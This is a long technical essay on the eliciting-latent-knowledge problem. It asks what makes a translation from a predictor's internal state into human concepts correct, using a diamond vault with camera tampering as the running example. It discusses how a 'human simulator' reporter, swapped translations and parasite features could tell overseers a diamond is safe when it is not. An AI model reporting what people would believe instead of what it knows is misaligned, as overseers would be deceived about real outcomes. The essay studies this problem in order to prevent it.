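Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

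(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting values, repeated ten times, found a φ that maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It splits the middle cell about equally between the old second and third. Under this translation, only the right end satisfies the goal, as one would hope.

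The three inner cells look the same to the agent, but the method distinguishes them because stepping left from the second cell brings the left end into view and stepping left from the fourth does not. The method also can't swap left and right, because both models use the same names for the actions and the views at the two ends.

### A fake that behaves like a safe diamond

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. Suppose that in state X, someone has tampered with the sensors so that a human would think the world was in state Y. The intended translation of X is "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But translating X as Y itself reproduces the human's dynamics exactly, so the method ranks that translation higher.

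A case with three states shows how this can happen. The human's states are "safe", "gone" and "faked", where "faked" means that the diamond is gone but the picture still shows one. The human believes that a safe diamond stays safe, and that a faked picture breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step, revealing the empty pedestal. The predictor has learned the reverse, that a faked picture lasts forever and a thief takes a safe diamond with probability 0.1 at each step. In both models, "gone" is permanent.

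If φ translates the fake as "safe" and the real diamond as "faked", all the transitions and observations match, and the quantity to be minimised is zero. The intended translation can't reach zero, because in the human's model a safe diamond never disappears. The criterion therefore selects the translation that mislabels exactly the two states that matter, because the human was wrong about which of them is stable.

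The human simulator can also do well on a test of dynamics, because its answers come from human inference and so tend to follow one another as a human would expect. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why a translation is consistent. If one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another for "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them, then the predictor's structure explains why the first usually leads to the second. The human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about this approach in 2021, though they had no good account of what a "reason" for consistency is. Requiring the causal arrows to match is one simple way to make the idea precise.

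### Two translations with the same graph

In the model with two latent variables, the human's graph is D → C ← T and the predictor's is x → C ← y. Suppose a translation must read D and T each from a single latent variable and preserve the rule C = D OR T. As before, D and T must both be 0 when x and y are both 0, so each can only be x, y or constantly 0. D OR T then equals x OR y only if one of D and T is x and the other is y. Of the 27 translations that preserve the picture, only the intended translation and the swapped one remain.

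The requirement rightly excludes the human simulator, whose D depends on both x and y, but it is too strict for general use. In the example where the predictor has a node for every position in space, the intended translation must use many nodes to locate the diamond. A more lenient rule would let each human variable depend on a group of latent variables, as long as the groups don't overlap. In the small model, this readmits the human simulator and the paranoid translation, because in each, D uses both latent variables and T uses none. Requiring both D and T to vary excludes them again. The swapped translation passes every version of the requirement.

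It passes because the graph is symmetric. An automorphism of a graph is a rearrangement of its nodes that preserves their connections. Sánchez García (2018) notes in *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* that if the graph has directions and weights, the rearrangement must preserve those too. Exchanging D and T in D → C ← T preserves the arrows and the OR rule. C has to stay in place because both models share it.

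Any one-to-one translation that preserves structure will still preserve it if one of these symmetries follows it. So if one such translation exists, there are exactly as many as the human's model has symmetries, counting the trivial one that moves nothing. Here that number is two. (The mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical version of this worry, about all knowledge of pure structure.)

Anything that is true of D but not of T can break the symmetry. Suppose tampering leaves a trace L in a log file that nobody reads, so the graph is D → C ← T → L. T now has two outgoing arrows and D has one, so they can't change places, even though L is unobserved. But suppose the diamond also presses on a spring S under the pedestal:

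S ← D → C ← T → L.

If the rules for S and L have the same form, we can exchange D with T and S with L at the same time, so the symmetry returns. Adding detail helps only if it differs between the two sides.

A less symmetric rule may not help either. Suppose tampering hides the diamond instead of faking it, so that C = D AND NOT T, and the predictor's latent variables x and y satisfy C = x AND NOT y. The translation D = NOT y, T = NOT x satisfies the rule as well as the intended one, D = x, T = y. But it reports a diamond whenever nobody has tampered with the camera, and tampering whenever the diamond is missing. A structural criterion has to determine which value means "present" as well as which variable means "diamond".

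Dynamics can break the symmetry if, for example, a person can repair a camera but can't recover a stolen diamond. But if the human is wrong about this difference, matching the dynamics may favor the swapped translation, as it did with the lasting fake.

### Arrows that observations leave open

Matching the arrows in the predictor's causal graph to those in the human's makes sense only if they point the same way, and accurate forecasts don't guarantee that. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences between variables. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) explain in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that, without further assumptions, even a perfect method can recover a causal graph from observations only up to Markov equivalence.

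Suppose a robber's arrival (R) causes the diamond to go missing (M), which sets off an alarm (A). The human's graph is R → M → A, and it gives the joint probability

P(R) P(M | R) P(A | M).

By Bayes' rule, this equals P(A) P(M | A) P(R | M), which belongs to the graph A → M → R. It also equals P(M) P(R | M) P(A | M), which belongs to R ← M → A. In all three graphs, R and A are independent once M is known. Only R → M ← A differs, because its R and A are independent but may become dependent once M is known.

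The human uses the first graph, R → M → A, but a predictor could use A → M → R and forecast equally well. The intended translation would then reverse both arrows, so the criterion would reject it. A translation that reads "robber" from the alarm variable and "alarm" from the robber variable would match the human's arrows, and it would also match the probabilities if they are symmetric enough. If the alarm is an observation that both models share, this swap isn't possible, and no translation would meet the criterion.

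This problem differs from the swap of D and T. Under a rule that Jahn and colleagues take from earlier work, an arrow from v to w is reversible if v's parents are the same as w's other parents. In D → C ← T, C has T as its other parent while D has no parents, so the arrow from D to C is fixed. Even if we know the direction of every arrow in this graph, we may not know which cause is the diamond.

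The number of graphs equivalent to a typical graph depends on which graphs are typical. If every pair of n variables is connected, the number is n!, but the average is much smaller. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) gives a mean class size of 3.731 for ten variables. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that the expected size stays bounded as the number of variables grows, if every graph without cycles is equally likely.

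But most graphs chosen this way are dense. Jahn and colleagues show that in sparse random graphs, where each variable has only a few neighbours on average, the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Such graphs contain many reversible arrows that share no endpoints, and k of these give at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs. If there may also be unmeasured common causes, the expected size of the class is at least exponential in n², and equivalent graphs can even differ in which variables are connected. Human models of the world are presumably sparse and leave out many common causes, so the large class sizes seem more relevant here than the small ones. Experiments that intervene on the variables can reduce the number of equivalent graphs.

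### When the human's model is wrong

Even if the predictor's causal arrows all point the right way, the human's model may be too coarse, like that of the observer who has never thought of tampering. Suppose this observer's only states are "safe" and "gone", while the predictor has a third, a permanent fake. The intended translation of the fake as "gone" makes de Blanc's quantity infinite, because in the human's model a picture of a diamond is impossible when the diamond is gone. If the real diamond is also permanent, translating the fake as "safe" makes the quantity only 2 bits, because "safe" maps back at random to either the real diamond or the fake.

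The Arbital page describes a more extreme case, in which its diamond-making agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis it can consider is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond outside the simulation. The common-sense response would be to reinterpret a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, but according to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for doing this in general.

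A translation that had to preserve the human's physics exactly would have a similar problem. If the human's physics is classical, an accurate predictor won't model real atoms as obeying it exactly, so the best match for "atom" might be a simulated atom in a computer running a classical physics program.

If the predictor also models the people who watch the vault, it may represent their beliefs with a variable for each one in their own model and the same relations between them, which would be an even closer match. Christiano and colleagues warn of finding a neuron that means "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that its relations to other neurons might reveal this meaning. For example, the picture comes after the diamond in the causal order but before the belief. A criterion could use this difference, but only by giving links to shared observations priority over the rest of the graph,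 where the predictor's copy of human beliefs may fit better than its variables for the facts.

Accepting an approximate match is reasonable, since the intended translation of an imperfect human model will usually be approximate, and it works in the corridor example. But a wrong translation may match more closely, as with the permanent fake, so limiting the total mismatch is not enough. The criterion would have to account for which parts of the human's model are mistaken. It would also have to handle models with several levels. For example, an aircraft designer thinks about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and according to Arbital, nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with such a model.

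### Does structure suffice in practice?

These examples are tiny, and symmetry may be much rarer in large models. A person has many concepts, connected in irregular ways, and a wrong translation would have to preserve all of those connections. *Approximate Network Symmetry* (2020) notes that almost all large random graphs have no symmetry.

An exact match isn't necessary either. *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (Wu, Xu and Yu, 2021) studies when it is possible to match the nodes of two noisy, unlabeled copies of a network. In one version, every pair of nodes has a random weight in each copy, and the corresponding weights have correlation ρ. When the number of nodes, n, is large, it is possible to match every node correctly if ρ² is slightly above 4 log n / n, but impossible to match more than a tiny fraction if it is slightly below. For 10,000 nodes,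 this threshold is a correlation of only about 0.06. Finding the match could take an impractical amount of computation, but that doesn't matter if we only want to define a correct translation.

Real networks are less favourable than random ones because many are "richly symmetric", as MacArthur (2007) found in *On Automorphism Groups of Networks*. According to Sánchez García, real networks typically have a core that no symmetry affects, with many small groups of interchangeable nodes attached to it. D and T are such a group if they affect everything else only through the picture. So structure might identify most of a person's concepts but not distinguish D from T.

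In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) also align trained models by structure alone, using the distances between data points and the density of points in each region. They prove that this structure determines a unique alignment if and only if the data have no symmetry, and that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove any symmetry. On two models of handwritten digits with different priors, their method correctly matched 95.5 per cent of test images, using samples with no images in common.

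Photographs of faces were harder, because a face and its mirror image are about equally common. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs and matched faces to their mirror images in the other seven. These failures show that a near-symmetry can be enough to cause a swapped translation in a real model. The uniqueness result, like most of the identifiability theorems, also does not cover latent states that produce identical observations, such as a real diamond and a perfect fake.

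Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, report that aligning by geometry, with few or no labels, can match supervised results on tasks such as pairing words across languages. Alignment between vision and language models is coarser. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) found that on average 15.4 per cent of candidates were closer than the true match, compared with 50 per cent for random matching and 0.06 per cent for a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Alignment worked better where the two geometries were more similar, but the usual measures of similarity need matched pairs. Without any pairs, Schnaus and colleagues cannot reliably tell whether two models are similar enough to align.

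The experiment closest to translation into human concepts is by Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. People and language models rated the similarity of pairs drawn from 93 colours, and an algorithm matched the colours using only those ratings. It matched 91.4 per cent correctly between people with typical colour vision and GPT-4. The figure was 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 7.5 per cent for people with red-green colour blindness. Chance is about 1 per cent.

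Overall similarity poorly predicted how well the algorithm matched colours. A standard mathematical colour space had a correlation of 0.71 with the typical ratings, close to GPT-4's 0.77, but the algorithm matched only 4.3 per cent of its colours. So structure can be enough to align a model's concepts with human ones, but a modest difference in structure can make the matching fail.

This evidence makes it plausible that structure could identify many ordinary concepts in a predictor that models the world roughly as people do. The evidence is much weaker for cases of tampering. The theorem about noisy copies assumes random errors, but human errors are systematic and probably concentrated where plans are too complicated to follow. A planner that selects for good-looking footage also tends to find fakes that behave just as people expect a safe diamond to behave. The real diamond and the fake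 are then nearly symmetric in the graph, however irregular the rest of it is.

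## Is it correct if it behaves the same under counterfactuals?

The owner of a predictor can pause the program, set one of its latent variables to any value, let it continue and see what footage it forecasts. Nobody can do this to the vault. Setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes is called an intervention. People also have expectations about interventions. For example, they expect that putting a diamond on an empty pedestal will make one appear in the footage. A criterion can therefore require that whatever the translation counts as "adding a diamond" inside the predictor have the effects a person expects from adding a diamond.

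Such tests have a clear advantage over comparing forecasts because they tolerate errors about frequencies. Under the strict probability criterion, someone who misjudged how often plans lose the diamond ended up with the swapped translation. Interventions on the latent variables avoid this problem because they override whatever normally makes tampering common or rare.

### Exact transformation

The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. A causal model has a set of variables and, for each one, a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running a model M means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value, and Run(M) is the result. An intervention i replaces some of the rules with constants, which gives a new model, M_i.

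Let L be the detailed model (here the predictor) and H the simpler one (the human's). A function τ turns states of L into states of H, and a function ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the predictor and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the human's model. Every state of the human's model and every intervention on it under consideration must also have a counterpart in the predictor.

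Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with a circuit of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal:

B₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂, B₂ = A₃ XNOR A₄, Y = B₁ XNOR B₂.

The circuit solves a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. They show two pairs of objects and ask whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

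Unlike an exact transformation, a constructive abstraction must specify where in L each variable of H is. It divides the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H, perhaps with some left over. Each group alone determines the value of its variable. For example, in a small neural network that solves the same task, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together the two units represent B₁, which is 1 when x₁ = x₂. Another two units represent B₂ in the same way.

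Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly, because most units help represent several things. The theory therefore allows an alignment map, a one-to-one function φ that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. To intervene, one applies φ, changes a coordinate, applies the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some such recoding. Whether a system implements a computation therefore always depends on which recodings are permitted.

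A recoding can add a variable that the original circuit lacks. For example, a second circuit could compute E₁ = A₁ XNOR A₂ and use a single rule to compute E₂, the answer to the whole question, directly from all four inputs. The output copies E₂. No variable in this circuit compares A₃ with A₄, but defining B₁ = E₁ and B₂ = E₁ XNOR E₂ turns it into the first circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 then requires both fixing E₁ at 1 and replacing the rule for E₂ with A₃ XNOR A₄, so the intervention itself adds the missing comparison.

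### Searching for an alignment map

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which use only values that the network produces on real inputs. They run the network on a "source" input and record the part of its state that supposedly holds some variable. Then they run it on a "base" input, overwrite that part with the recorded values and let the run finish. The simpler model predicts what the output should be.

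*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) shows why the choice of coordinates matters. Its example network computes the AND of two inputs. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying h₁ from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. If h₁ held the first input, the output should have become true. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes each new coordinate equal one of the inputs, and every test then succeeds.

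The same paper introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation. A researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the method compares the network's output after the interchange with the output the algorithm implies. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interchanges after which the two outputs agree.

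The method scored 100 per cent with the XNOR algorithm on a network trained to compare pairs. It also scored 100 per cent on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The algorithm for that task had one inner variable, for whether the first of the differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the part of the model that matched this variable represented the two words separately and did not encode the relation between them. So the perfect score did not establish that the model had the algorithm's variable.

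A variable can also pass because it contains the whole answer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers and compared several algorithms with it. The algorithm whose only inner variable was the total scored perfectly at every layer, even in early layers where the three numbers were still separate. Algorithms that first added two of the numbers fitted the middle layers only partly, so Pîslar and colleagues combined algorithms and used different ones for different inputs. In the vault example, a translation might similarly be right on most inputs but wrong when someone tampers with the camera. If tampering is rare in the test set, the average score would barely change.

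### Interventions on two latent variables

In the model where C = a OR b, suppose first that we can intervene only by setting a and b. D must then depend on one of them and T on the other, and both D and T must be able to take either value. As in the previous section, only the intended and swapped translations satisfy the OR rule. The swapped translation passes every intervention test because setting b to 1 changes the picture in the same way as setting a to 1.

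The human simulator with D = C and T = 0 fails. A person can ask what would happen if someone tampered with the camera, but no state of the predictor translates to T = 1, so the predictor has no corresponding intervention. The counterfactual criterion improves on the lenient one, which accepted that simulator, but it does not exclude every simulator. The reporter that used the predictor's state as a random seed gave the same answers as the swapped translation, so it passes too.

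Six translations pass if we may recode the latent variables before intervening, provided the recoding is one-to-one and preserves the picture. In these translations, D and T are any two of a, b and a XOR b, in either order. The same six met the strict criterion when every latent variable had probability 1/2, but here they pass whatever the probabilities are.

One of the six is D = a, T = a XOR b. The table starts with the diamond in place and the camera sound (a = 1, b = 0), and shows what happens under three of the translations when someone sets one of the human's variables to 0.

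| Translation | How it describes the state | After setting D to 0 | After setting T to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: D = a, T = b | D = 1, T = 0 | a = 0, b = 0; no diamond in picture | a = 1, b = 0; diamond in picture |
| Swapped: D = b, T = a | D = 0, T = 1 | a = 1, b = 0; diamond in picture | a = 0, b = 0; no diamond in picture |
| Mixed: D = a, T = a XOR b | D = 1, T = 1 | a = 0, b = 1; diamond in picture | a = 1, b = 1; diamond in picture |

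Every picture in the table matches what D OR T predicts. Under the mixed translation, "removing the tampering" means setting b to 1, which tampers with the camera. The test can't detect this because the diamond is in place, so it appears in the picture either way.

Forbidding recodings would exclude the mixed translation here, but only because the predictor happens to use a and b. If training had produced the variables u = a and v = a XOR b instead, the picture would still follow an OR rule, C = u OR v. Without recodings, the criterion would accept both D = u, T = v and D = v, T = u, but reject the intended translation, which needs T = u XOR v. So the right class of recodings depends on how the predictor encodes the facts, which is part of what we want to learn from a translation.

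Errors in the human's model also cause problems. If the observer has never thought of tampering, the human simulator is again the only translation that passes.

The intended translation can also fail when the models include the causes of the latent variables. Suppose that both models have a variable for the plan, and that one plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, although the human expects it to do nothing. Choosing this plan is an intervention in both models. In the human's model it leads to D = 1, so an exact transformation must also give D = 1 after the same intervention in the predictor's model. The intended translation gives D = 0, so it fails. Testing only the effects of D and T avoids this failure, but it ignores everything the human knows about what makes diamonds disappear.

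It is also unclear which causal structure to test. Interventions can show which variables a predictor computes from which others, and so distinguish the equivalent graphs of the previous section. But if the predictor infers the robber from the alarm, setting its alarm variable changes its robber variable, whereas people don't think that setting off an alarm makes a robber appear. The intended translation then fails the test even if the predictor is right about both events.

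### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem with recodings is general. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function on each layer. The result covers interventions that use values some input would produce, possibly after other such interventions.

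The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are. The second is that no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third is that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it. The fourth is that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. The fifth is that the network already gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

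The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since no layer loses information, a layer's activations identify the input and therefore determine the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map puts the value of the variable in its own coordinate and keeps the information it needs about earlier variables in the spare coordinates. When someone overwrites that value, the inverse map must return activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore perform the steps of the algorithm that the network is supposed to perform.

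This is a problem if we want a criterion for correct translation. If the algorithm is a person's model of how plans lead to footage, the coordinate for "diamond" contains whatever that model computes from the plan, so the construction gives a human simulator even if the network also represents the theft. The last assumption fails when the predictor and the human forecast different footage, but then no exact transformation exists, because the two models' forecasts differ before any intervention.

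The experiments show that suitable maps exist for networks that cannot do the task, and that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network and the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even for untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

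A second set of experiments tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model reads that Kristi gave something to someone, and should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Of four models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy before and throughout training.

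Every type of map failed on an algorithm that simply copies the first object into its inner variable. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, apparently because the maps were not flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When they trained a map for the language task with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. They suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

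Requiring a translation to generalise is sensible, and it would exclude maps that work like lookup tables. But it doesn't help choose among the six translations of the two latent variables. All six pass in all four possible states, so there is no unseen state in which five of them could fail.

### Parasite features

Permitting only linear maps, as most interpretability research does, is not safe either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They start with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and imagine adding a neuron whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. One would not expect to find in this model the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

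A coordinate can also point halfway between the useless neuron and the direction in the model's activations that controls whether the verb is plural. If the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, both with singular subjects, the two runs differ by 2 along the neuron. Copying the combined coordinate moves the base run by 1 along the neuron, which has no effect, and by 1 along the direction for plural verbs, which may be enough to change "is" to "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, but the alignment map created that connection.

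A parasite feature joins two directions in this way. A discriminative direction separates inputs according to some property, and a steering direction changes the output. For any invertible linear map, copying one coordinate from a source to a base changes the activations h as follows:

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w.

The vector r is the direction the intervention reads from, w is the direction it writes along, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The map can read from the discriminative direction and write mostly along the steering direction. They prove that a linear map can always do this if inputs of the same class are close enough together, relative to the distance between the classes and the push needed to change the output. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the difference, so the classes must be further apart. They also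 prove that rotations can produce parasites under stricter conditions.

The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects across layers. The same method worked in Qwen2 1.5B. In the best layer, the intervention raised the odds of the target verb form by a factor of about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

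The other main experiment was about a rule that researchers might seriously propose. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it may have a variable for whether to carry a one. Copying "no carry" into a run on 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could control the answer. However, they could also make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy, and nobody supposes that the model contains all those rules.

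Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, about as much as removing random ones. *Parasite Features* treats this as strong evidence that addition does not depend on the two coordinates, while noting that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The model may represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

These results also weaken the argument that a map is correct because it generalises. The addition maps worked on new pairs of problems. In another experiment, a map made Llama's judgement of a review depend on its topic, with "positive" for entertainment and "negative" for food. Even when the test used nouns and adjectives absent from training, the intervention made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one, on average.

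A translation could respond to interventions as a person would expect and still be dangerous. Suppose a predictor forecasts camera footage of a vault meant to hold a diamond. One direction in the predictor separates plans that look innocent to people from plans that look suspicious, and another controls whether the footage shows a diamond. A translation could read "diamond present" from the first direction but write changes to the second. Adding a diamond through the translation would then make one appear in the footage. In ordinary use, though, the translation would report a diamond whenever the plan looked innocent, whether or not the diamond was there.

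For the experiments, Sutter and colleagues propose mapping the outputs produced by moving the activations to each point in the two-dimensional space. In genuine agreement between singular subjects and verbs, the inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. For the parasites, the discriminative and steering directions were at right angles. This is useful evidence, but a parasite's two directions must by definition be causally independent, and the paper has no general definition of causal independence. One of its two sufficient conditions is that the directions concern conceptually unrelated features, such as gender and number. Applying that condition to a predictor requires knowing which features the directions represent, which is the translation the criterion was supposed to provide. The swapped translation is not a parasite anyway, because it reads and writes the same variable,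 and the predictor uses that variable.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system, such as a brain, carry out a particular computation. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that it does so if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Putnam himself in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, argued that this kind of condition is far too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states. If we map the first to a program's first state, the second to its second, and so on, the condition implies that the rock runs the program.

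David Chalmers replied that the computation's states must have several components, each realised in its own part of the system. The causal relations between the parts must match those between the components, even for transitions that don't actually happen, which rules out the simple mapping for the rock. Constructive abstraction is a precise version of this reply. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the 2025 theorem as a still stronger triviality argument, because it shows that every algorithm meets the requirements for counterfactuals and separate components. This is possible because the alignment map supplies whatever parts the network lacks.

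They accept the result and see nothing wrong with an unrestricted mapping if the only aim is to control one particular system, since it can be used to find the changes that produce each effect. But they argue that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. People want explanations that predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by the XNOR algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Variables native to the system's own way of working give a reason to expect this, but a contrived mapping does not. As evidence, they cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped to predict whether language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

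This is a good reason to prefer some mappings to others, and it can sometimes separate the six translations. Suppose the predictor later learns to forecast what a visitor who can't be fooled will feel by touch. Someone who reads D from a will anticipate the result, but someone who uses the swapped translation won't. If the predictor also learns to forecast a log entry that records b, the mixed translation fails too. However, extra sensors helped in the same way earlier, and neither approach helps when no observation can expose a fake.

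Appealing to native variables favours the intended translation in a network that uses a and b, but the mixed one in a network that uses a and a XOR b. Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves expect the appropriate restrictions to vary between systems and tasks, and they connect claims about representation to the purpose of the explanation. That leaves open which purpose would make one translation correct for someone who wants to know about the diamond.

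They hold that a variable represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the variable could misrepresent the property. The third condition raises another difficulty for exact matching. Suppose that a network follows the XNOR algorithm except on one pair of unequal inputs, which it treats as equal. A more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. We can say that the network makes a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, although it matches less well. Similarly, the intended translation may match less well than a rival because the human's model is wrong, so a high score under interventions isn't enough to show that a translation is correct.

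*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not supply the missing restriction. It starts from the fact that more than one alignment map can connect a detailed model to a simpler one, and it studies representations from which one can recover the network's output at every layer. In the vault, the output is the picture, which all six translations already get right.

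*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not determine where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. It therefore uses constructive abstractions, which specify a group of variables for each concept, and considers how an abstraction carries over to a recoded model. This requires an abstraction to start from. The paper also relies on the result that a one-to-one recoding followed by an exact transformation is also an exact transformation. Swapping a and b is such a recoding, so the swapped translation gets the same result as the intended one on every test.

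## Does the simplest translation win?

Requiring a translation to preserve predictions, causal structure or behaviour under interventions still leaves several candidates. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. By the same rule, the correct translation could be defined as the one that has the shortest description, or takes the least computation, among those that pass the other tests.

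We have good reason to hope that this rule selects the intended translation. To answer even one question, the human simulator needs the human's entire model and a way to do inference in it, while the direct translator only needs to locate each concept in the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator's advantage grows if someone trains a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator then needs to locate only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs what people know about cameras, thieves and light.

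The argument is weaker if the predictor already contains a model of people, which it may need to forecast what they do. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of work with Christiano, argues that once a system has learned both its own model of the world and the human's model, it needs very few extra bits to connect the two through observations. Christiano and colleagues later set this possibility aside because a simulator can be shorter than the direct translator even if it borrows nothing from the predictor.

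### When a concept is hard to locate

The human simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the direct translator gets longer as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts, and nothing obvious limits that distance. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translator must identify which bodies are people. If it works with molecules, atoms or fields, the translator must also specify how each level makes up the one above. With enough levels, the direct translator becomes longer than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues grant that nobody could extend this example forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

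Their Game of Life world, where the predictor tracks cells and humans see only cell counts, makes the comparison more exact. The human theory has five kinds of object, A to E, and two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable". Its rules are short. For example, an E has size 13 and moves in a straight line at speed 2, and an active region emits an E on 0.1 per cent of steps. The human simulator must contain these rules, whereas the intended translator instead needs the exact pattern of cells for each object.

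Now make the objects larger. If an object fills a box of n cells, listing its pattern can take n bits, one for each cell. The human's rules for it contain only a few numbers, such as its size and speed, and writing a number up to n takes about log₂ n bits. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five objects needs three such numbers and that the rest of the human's theory takes 10,000 bits. The two descriptions then have these lengths:

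| Cells per object (n) | Patterns for the intended translator (5n bits) | Rules for the human simulator (10,000 + 15 log₂ n bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | about 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | about 10,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | about 10,300 |

The simulator becomes the shorter of the two at about 2,000 cells per object, even though the human's words still mean the same thing.

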